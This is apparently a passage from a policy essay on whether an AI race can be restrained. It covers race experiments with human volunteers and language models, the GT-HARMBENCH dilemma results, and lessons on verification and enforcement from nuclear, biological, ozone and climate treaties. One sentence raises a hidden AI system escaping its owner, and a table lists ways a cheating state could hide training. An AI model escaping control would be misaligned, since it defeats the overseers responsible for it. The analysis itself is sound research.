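In all these games, people pay to avoid a disaster, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people a reason to cause one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other company.

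In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival chose. A player earned 2.4 points for being unsafe against a safe rival, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe rival. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

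The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who had been unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 per cent risk if the maximum was 60 per cent. The loser faced no risk. The first three rows of the table are calculated from these rules for a race of exactly nine rounds, and the last row shows what the volunteers did.

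| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points each, if both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Points each, if both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Points for being unsafe once against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe choices by the volunteers | 64% | 56% | 56% |

With a 10 per cent maximum, the players had nothing to gain by both being safe. At the higher levels they had much to gain, yet they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. The third row suggests why. A single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that is always safe, and it brings little risk even when the maximum is 90 per cent. However, the rival can respond with unsafe moves too.

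The experimenters had expected people to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but people did not. Players' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either. The experimenters then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. For a player who had just chosen the safe option and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing the unsafe one, an unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65 per cent.

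Part of that link may reflect differences between pairs. If some pairs are reckless throughout, one player's unsafe moves will follow the other's even if neither is reacting to the other. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the link was less than half as strong and no longer quite statistically significant.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one who was behind was somewhat more likely to turn unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen each option equally often chose the unsafe one about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these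 findings were exploratory and that one round's choices need not have caused the next round's.

The experiment also left out the shared hazard, since each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Governments in an AI race would impose much of the risk on others, which gives them more reason to be reckless than these players had.

### Language models as players

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the AI race with seven language models in place of the volunteers. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). It was 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 56 per cent for the human volunteers.

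The similarity between the last two figures means little, because people vary in how they play much more than copies of one model do. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play, human players appeared in all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. People also responded mainly to the opponent's last move, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead and those of two Gemini models more on the stated level of risk.

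The models may also not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well an eighth model, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, though the rules had not changed. Stronger models would probably do better, but none of the other seven took the test.

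*GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers more games, with 1,535 written dilemmas based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. The 15 models tested, again playing copies of themselves, made the best choices for both sides together in 61 per cent of cases. The figure was 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 per cent in stag hunts and 77 per cent in games of chicken.

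The models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose restraint 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent, so a different selection of 15 models could have produced a very different average. The way the games were presented also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models made the equilibrium choice, mutual defection, 91 per cent of the time.

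Adding a trusted mediator who privately advised each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Letting the two sides exchange messages helped overall, but in chicken it raised the share of games in which both sides crashed from 6 to 26 per cent. This fits the theory of chicken, in which a player who trusts a rival to yield has a reason to race.

Armed forces and companies have begun to use language models, so it matters how the models behave in such dilemmas. But these results are weak evidence about how governments behave. A model has no stake in the outcome, and it has no voters, generals or budget. Its training data include a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects may be repeating the textbook answer. And if the wording of a question can change a model's choice while the payoffs stay the same, that choice is weak evidence of how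 anybody else would respond to those payoffs.

### From volunteers to governments

Human volunteers at least have something to lose, though students risking €15 have far less at stake than nuclear powers. That difference matters less for predicting how those powers would behave than it seems. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the greatest uncertainty that cooperation can survive depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of a chip, so multiplying every sum by a billion would leave it at 15.8 chips.

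Experiments can test only limited losses relative to the cost of restraint, because experimenters can't take more from volunteers than they first gave them. The Magdeburg students received €31 each. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A disaster that killed most of a country's people would be an even larger loss relative to the cost of restraint. The experiments may underestimate cooperation against the worst dangers, if governments believe in those dangers.

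Volunteers differ from governments in other ways, some of which make cooperation easier for governments and some harder. The Magdeburg students were anonymous and played for money only once, so breaking a pledge had no later consequences for them, whereas a state that cheats has to go on dealing with its rivals. But the students decided for themselves and paid at once, while a president who signs an agreement needs a legislature and several successors to keep paying for it. Most of the games also gave every player the same resources, which no real set of rivals has.

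The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the totals. Students from the same university bought half as many chips when the only difference was that they did not know where the threshold was. This is good evidence that knowing the threshold mattered, even though we don't know how many chips a finance minister would have bought.

In all of these experiments, the players also received the same odds from someone they had no reason to doubt. Governments make their own estimates, and the American president calls the danger from AI a hoax. Suppose three of Milinski's six players believed the risk of loss was 90 per cent and the other three believed it was 10 per cent. The sceptics would pay nothing, because they would expect to keep €36 on average. The other three could then reach the €120 target only by each paying in all €40, which would leave them with no savings to protect.

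## Whether cheating can be detected in time

Even if two governments agree about a danger, an agreement between them may collapse if one can cheat in secret. Fearon's bargaining model implies that the more a government stands to gain by cheating, the sooner the other must detect the breach for the agreement to hold.

### How much delay pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that either race or pace themselves, advancing at speed g alongside safety research. To cover hidden progress, they extend the model so that each firm's newest capabilities stay inside the firm for a fixed lag L. The capabilities earn money, add to the danger and become visible to the rival only after that lag. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other firm pacing, and races for ever once it sees otherwise.

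A firm that secretly starts to race moves at speed 1 while its rival moves at the slower speed g. If the rival takes time L to find out, the cheater is by then ahead by L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but the gap never closes because both now move at full speed. If g is one half and L is a year, the cheater keeps a permanent lead equal to half a year of racing, and it earns extra profits from this lead until a disaster ends them.

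Suppose again that the danger is a constant λ, and let a, b and r be the same profit and discount rates as before. For each unit of current profit, cheating is worth

1/k − (1/k − 1/m)e^(−kL), where k = r + λ − a + gb and m = r + λ − a + b.

With no lag, this equals 1/m, the value of an open race. As the lag grows, it rises towards 1/k, the value of racing against a rival that never notices. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)), and the critical lag is the lag at which the two values are equal. The table uses the slow-growth firms from earlier (a = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = 0.5) with r = 0.15. The last column multiplies every rate by ten, including the danger rate.

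| Yearly danger, λ | Longest lag at which pacing holds | The same with every rate ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | pacing never holds | pacing never holds |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years | 2.6 months |
| 0.075 | 6.3 years | 7.5 months |
| 0.09 | 14 years | 17 months |
| 0.1 or more | any lag | any lag |

Detection matters only at intermediate levels of risk. At low risk, each firm prefers an open race to pacing, so perfect monitoring would not help. At high risk, a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never noticed, so neither firm needs to watch the other. The last column is more worrying for AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, and profits and dangers grow faster as a result, inspectors must work proportionally faster.

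A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a joint race is also an equilibrium at every lag. The model also assumes that hidden systems are harmless until their release. A real system could escape or be stolen while its owner was still keeping it secret, and the owner's rivals might first learn of the breach from the resulting disaster.

Faster detection can even do harm. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that race until each stops for good, and each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster is certain. If news travels quickly, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When each firm also suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops,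 and trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop immediately, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof. Only much faster detection restores the agreement. Two governments that each promised to halt as soon as satellites confirmed the other's halt could face the same problem.

### What nuclear treaties could check

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree how to check for them. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away, so no country had to admit inspectors. Underground tests were harder to check because seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites up to seven times a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita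 Khrushchev, offered no more than three visits. The two superpowers carried out more underground tests after 1963 than all the tests they had held before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

Soviet leaders kept refusing inspectors, so the United States and the Soviet Union checked the agreements of the early 1970s with satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. These methods suit missile silos, which are large and don't move.

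On-site inspection between the superpowers began in earnest with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO. Inspections continued for another ten years. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier because finding one banned missile proved a breach, whereas a numerical limit would have required them to count missiles.

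Russia began secretly developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, after the inspections had ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of the tests. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, and only the two together showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

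American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied any breach and apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because it also wanted to match the missiles of China, which the treaty did not bind. American officials had taken a few years to notice the problem, and the United States took eleven more to withdraw. That would have been far too long if the missile had been decisive, but the breach mattered little in military terms, which is one reason for the delay. James Mattis, the Secretary of Defense, said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

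New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Nothing has replaced its inspections, so each side has only its own satellites and spies to monitor the other. Russia had already stopped admitting inspectors and exchanging data in 2023, although both governments said that they still observed the limits, according to *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026). Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to join while its arsenal is much smaller, according to *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (KSAT, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension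 would have to be formal. In late September he complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

For about three years, the two countries claimed to respect limits that neither could inspect. This is less surprising given that each has around 1,700 deployed warheads and more than 2,000 others, so a few dozen hidden ones would change very little. Aschenbrenner made the same point about the treaties of the 1980s.

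### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed visits to suspicious sites, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

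A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, put its staff at about 70,000. Some 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. Several plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

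Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) describe how Moscow hid work on that scale. Biopreparat's institutes falsely told the public that they did civilian research, and told many of their staff that they worked on defence against germ attacks. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the purpose was offensive. A large organisation can therefore keep a secret if few of its members know it, although one scientist in the programme later scoffed at the idea that his colleagues had not guessed.

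Even a visible accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was violating the convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the convention, and no inspector had the right to investigate on site. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a standard history that calls Western intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

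In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and exposed it. American and British officials confronted Moscow the following spring and raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and in 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

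Fear of American cheating helped win support for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for that support to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money for a neglected science. He probably warned the leadership that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new germs. The United States had also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the abandoned American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that these reports affected Soviet decisions, though the history he wrote with Zilinskas allows that they may have strengthened an existing belief. Soviet officers told their scientists that the Americans were doing the same work, and without inspections the Americans could not prove otherwise.

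Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that by July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the chairman's draft as the basis for a deal. The United States then rejected the draft and said no amendment could save it.

The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that biological weapons work is harder to detect by inspection than chemical weapons work, in a speech reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable factories, which states can list and visit regularly, and an unlisted factory is itself suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be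 turned to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a small and nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might carry away business or defence secrets.

The argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against visits to places that somebody has named. British and American teams who toured Soviet and Russian sites in the early 1990s with Pasechnik's information found what they expected. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for the Clinton administration, said that the administration would have "embraced" the draft. Other specialists think the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments were holding out for terms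 that would have weakened the convention. Brugger reports in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether in December 2001, and that the uproar led delegates to suspend the conference for a year.

Most states seem to have complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. Iraq made anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, when it had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and American reports still question Russia's conduct. Few other cases are well established. The most likely explanation is that few armed forces want biological weapons. Cross and Carus argue in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the weapons' limited military usefulness, rather than any technical obstacle, is a main reason so few states have adopted them.

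The Soviet programme fits that explanation. Its bombs and spray tanks could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and its stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains in 1990. Historians do not yet know whom the weapons were meant for. Eighteen years of successful cheating gave Moscow no identifiable advantage, so in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a very long lag produced a lead of little value.

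States that seem to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention may not be complying. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, points out that small amounts of a biological agent can matter militarily and that the same germs have peaceful uses, so a judgement about compliance may depend on intent. Without inspections, a world in which every state complies looks much like one in which a few cheat carefully. The record supports the view that the convention states what countries don't want to do anyway, and it gives little reassurance about agreements to restrict a technology they want very much.

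### What inspectors could see of AI

Ordinary businesses use the same equipment for harmless work in AI, as they do in biology, but the most advanced AI work needs large, expensive facilities, as nuclear weapons do. The table gives a judgement of how visible each part of AI development is to a rival state.

| Part of AI development | Can a rival observe it? | How a cheat could hide it |
|---|---|---|
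| Advanced chips | Largely, because few companies make them and suppliers keep records | Smuggling, or chips bought before the agreement |
| Large data centres | Yes, from satellite images, heat and power use | Many smaller sites |
| Large training runs | Only with access to the site or its chips | Splitting the run, or passing it off as ordinary customer use |
| Small runs | Hardly | Ordinary rented computers |
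| Better algorithms | Hardly, except through spies or defectors | No special equipment is needed |
| Internal use of AI for research | Only through staff or resident evaluators | It looks like any other computing |

The proposals concentrate on the top half of the table. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people. Inspectors would look for undeclared clusters of chips, suppliers' documents would help reveal hidden data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether anyone had moved or altered the equipment. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to rule out secret rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

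Detection is weakest against training spread over many small sites, which is becoming more practical. But each extra site is another chance of discovery. If a cheat used ten hidden sites, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. Whistleblowers and records that trace each chip from factory to owner could also help expose small sites. In the Soviet case, a single defector revealed more than spies had in a decade, but he came forward 14 years after the treaty took effect.

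Counting chips would delay a cheat even if the count were imperfect. Suppose a treaty bans a training run that would take three months, and a cheat hides only 5 per cent of the chips needed to finish in that time. The run would then take five years. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the cheat could wait 18 months, start the run with the improved methods and finish in just under another year, or about two and a half years in all. A fixed limit on computing power therefore grows weaker every year, and inspectors who can't see the algorithms won't know by how much.

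Most of the equipment for this kind of checking has not yet been built and tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal tools were not yet technically feasible. They also argued that physical access could often substitute for these tools, since an inspector in a data centre can check some of what a secure chip would otherwise report. David Sacks's complaint that Washington "can't verify" a Chinese promise is therefore true of remote checks and partly true of algorithms. At large data centres, verification depends mainly on how much access the two governments would allow.

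Governments may not allow much inspection. In the 2001 talks on biological weapons, the United States objected that inspectors could steal business secrets. That concern is stronger for AI companies, whose most valuable asset is a file that a visitor might copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters, designed to protect trade secrets. Reaching an agreement would also take time. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for decades before accepting it in the INF Treaty, and the biological weapons talks ran for six and a half years before they failed.

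The hardest breach to detect would be a laboratory's use of AI systems to build their successors. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators, such as METR, which assesses the most advanced AI models, inside the companies. An evaluator who reports unreleased progress in effect shortens L. With the fast rates in the earlier table and instant detection, pacing can hold once the danger of disaster reaches about 39 per cent a year. That threshold would rise to about 51 per cent if inspectors came only every six months and a breach could stay hidden that long, but only to about 40 per cent if a resident evaluator reported within a week. Companies could admit evaluators without a treaty, but a rival government would have to believe the evaluators' reports.

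## Whether an agreement can reward members and penalise outsiders

Inspectors can only report a breach. The other members still need a way to penalise a member that cheats, and outsiders need a reason to join. The ozone treaty gave them one by offering members trade and money that outsiders could not have, and every state in the world joined. The climate treaties offered members very little that outsiders lacked, and global emissions are still close to their record high.

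### Ozone

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Thinner ozone causes more skin cancer and cataracts. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000.

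The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports the benefits and costs that the US Environmental Protection Agency expected at the time. The figures cover the United States alone and are in 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
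| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefit estimate relies on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the cost, so acting alone would still have been worthwhile if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for countries like the United States. The last row shows why the United States still wanted a treaty: other countries' emissions were growing, and American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the damage.

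The costs were low because companies found substitutes. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which gave American firms an early reason to look for them. DuPont, the largest producer, had once dismissed the link between CFCs and ozone loss as speculation. In 1986 it backed an international freeze and wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production could not move to those that stayed out. Britain resisted until its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, also saw a market in the replacements.

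Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, and India and China pointed out that countries with under a quarter of the world's population had used over 90 per cent of all CFCs. The protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use for ten years before cutting it. From 1990 a fund also paid their compliance costs. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

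### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

The protocol also penalised outsiders. UNEP's *Article 4*, the original text of the trade rules, obliged members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing products containing them. An outsider could avoid the import bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) uses payoffs for five states to show how a trade penalty on outsiders works. A state that joins gives up 5, but its restraint brings every state, including itself, 2. Trade with each partner is worth 3. In the last two rows, members and outsiders stop trading with each other.

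| Other states that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It joins, trade continues | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| It stays out, trade continues | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| It joins, trade stops | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| It stays out, trade stops | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

If states trade regardless of membership, each always gets 3 more by staying out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all five stay out and get 17 each, when they would each get 22 if all joined. If trade depends on membership, a state does better by joining once three others have, because it then gets 17 instead of 14. Each new member makes joining more attractive and leaves outsiders with fewer trading partners.

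Before that tipping point, the penalty makes joining less attractive. A state that joins alone loses all four of its trading partners and gets 2, whereas it would have got 14 had trade continued. The game is a stag hunt, and no state wants to join first. Negotiators can remove the risk by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The early signatories risked little, and the United States would have gained even if no other state had followed.

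Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its ban on trading CFCs with outsiders. Barrett thinks the threat was believable because carrying it out would have served members' own interests by stopping CFC production from moving abroad. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market left to outsiders also shrank with every new member. In 2009 the protocol became the first United Nations treaty that every state had ratified.

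It is hard to say how much the trade penalty contributed to this success. Sunstein mainly credits the favourable costs and benefits, and notes that many countries cut their CFCs early and by more than the treaty required. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually good, but thinks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which found that ratification by some countries led others to ratify because of the trade rules. The penalty and the fund probably mattered most to the states least at risk from ozone loss.

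### Climate treaties without a penalty

In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 instead set limits for individual industrial countries, which were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. The table gives figures from Barrett, which are measured against 1990 and exclude forests and land use.

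| | Kyoto limit | Emissions in 2005 | What the country did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | +16% | Never ratified |
| Canada | −6% | +25% | Ratified, then withdrew in 2011 |
| Japan | −6% | +7% | Stayed, but refused a second round of limits |
| Russia | 0% | −29% | Joined with a surplus it could sell |
| China and India | none | rising | Joined with nothing to cut |

Russia's emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so its limit under the Kyoto Protocol required no cuts. The countries that needed to make real cuts left, missed their limits or bought credits from others. None of the countries that left was penalised for it.

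Kyoto required a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes to cut an extra 130 in the next period. But each country also had to agree to its own next limit, so it could cancel the penalty by demanding a limit 130 tonnes looser. Members could also bar a country that broke the rules from trading emission permits, but barring a large seller would have raised prices for buyers who had kept them. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization. In 2003 the European Union won the right to retaliate against American steel tariffs and chose targets such as Florida's citrus fruit, shortly before an election year. President Bush lifted the tariffs before the retaliation began. The retaliation would have hurt only the United States, and the European Union, which the tariffs had harmed, was eager to impose it.

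A Montreal-style trade ban would have been much harder to apply to carbon. Although CFCs went into a limited set of products, experts still found it impracticable to police goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Nearly everything takes energy to make, and making two identical products in the same country can produce very different emissions. The terms were also worse for the United States. According to Sunstein, prominent analyses suggested that it would lose by complying with the Kyoto Protocol even if every other party complied too. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and a penalty strong enough to change the Senate's position might have started a trade war.

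Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett and Dannenberg note that an early draft contained options for trade measures, but the final agreement has none. Membership was nearly universal, as Barrett's coalition model would predict for a treaty that demands little. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

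The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That is about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, too small a change to show whether emissions have peaked. A path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 would need a 45 per cent cut by 2035, but current pledges, if all kept, would bring only 11 to 15 per cent. The gap between pledges and policies seems to have narrowed, but largely because the UN no longer counts the American pledge. American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

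The nearest thing to a penalty is the European Union's border charge on carbon. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a payment for the emissions from producing those goods, at the price European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, so a country can avoid the charge by taxing carbon itself, much as an outsider could escape the Montreal Protocol's import bans by meeting its limits. Turkey, a large exporter to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. But Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August the European Commission promised Washington more flexibility in applying the charge, which suggests that powerful outsiders can bargain a penalty down.

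### A climate club

The economist William Nordhaus (2015) doubts that charges on the carbon in traded goods can do much to bring countries into an agreement. For example, American coal-fired power stations emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. He proposes a climate club, whose members would all keep a minimum price on carbon and put the same small tariff on every import from non-members, whatever its carbon content.

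He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains. In one example, the other high-income countries are already members, the carbon price is $25 a tonne and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
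| No tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside the club, but the tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that $44.1 billion comes from taxing countries that are still outside, so that part disappears as they join. Once every country has joined, a member stays only because it would face the tariff if it left. A 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it left, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save on climate policy.

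Nordhaus ran the model with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent and four carbon prices. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or nearly all join at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Nine of 15 join at 1%, and all or nearly all at 2 to 3% |
| $50 | 36% | Thirteen of 15 join at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | Few join until the tariff is near 10%, and even then not all |

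The club fails at a carbon price of $100 a tonne because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price. When the price rises from $25 to $100, a member cuts four times as many tonnes at four times the average cost per tonne, so it pays about 16 times as much. The harm from a given tariff stays the same. At some mid-range tariffs, a $100 target even led to a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because so many countries chose to face the tariff rather than join.

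These results assume that outsiders will not retaliate, which Nordhaus would secure by changing trade law before the club starts. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would not be believable, because a country that faces a tariff usually gains by imposing its own. The five-state table above already includes retaliation. Without it, a club could sometimes grow from a single member. With it, a state never gains by joining until more than half of the others have joined. When the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, China responded within days with tariffs of 125 per cent. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that an embargo could be "unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive", depending on how the countries differ.

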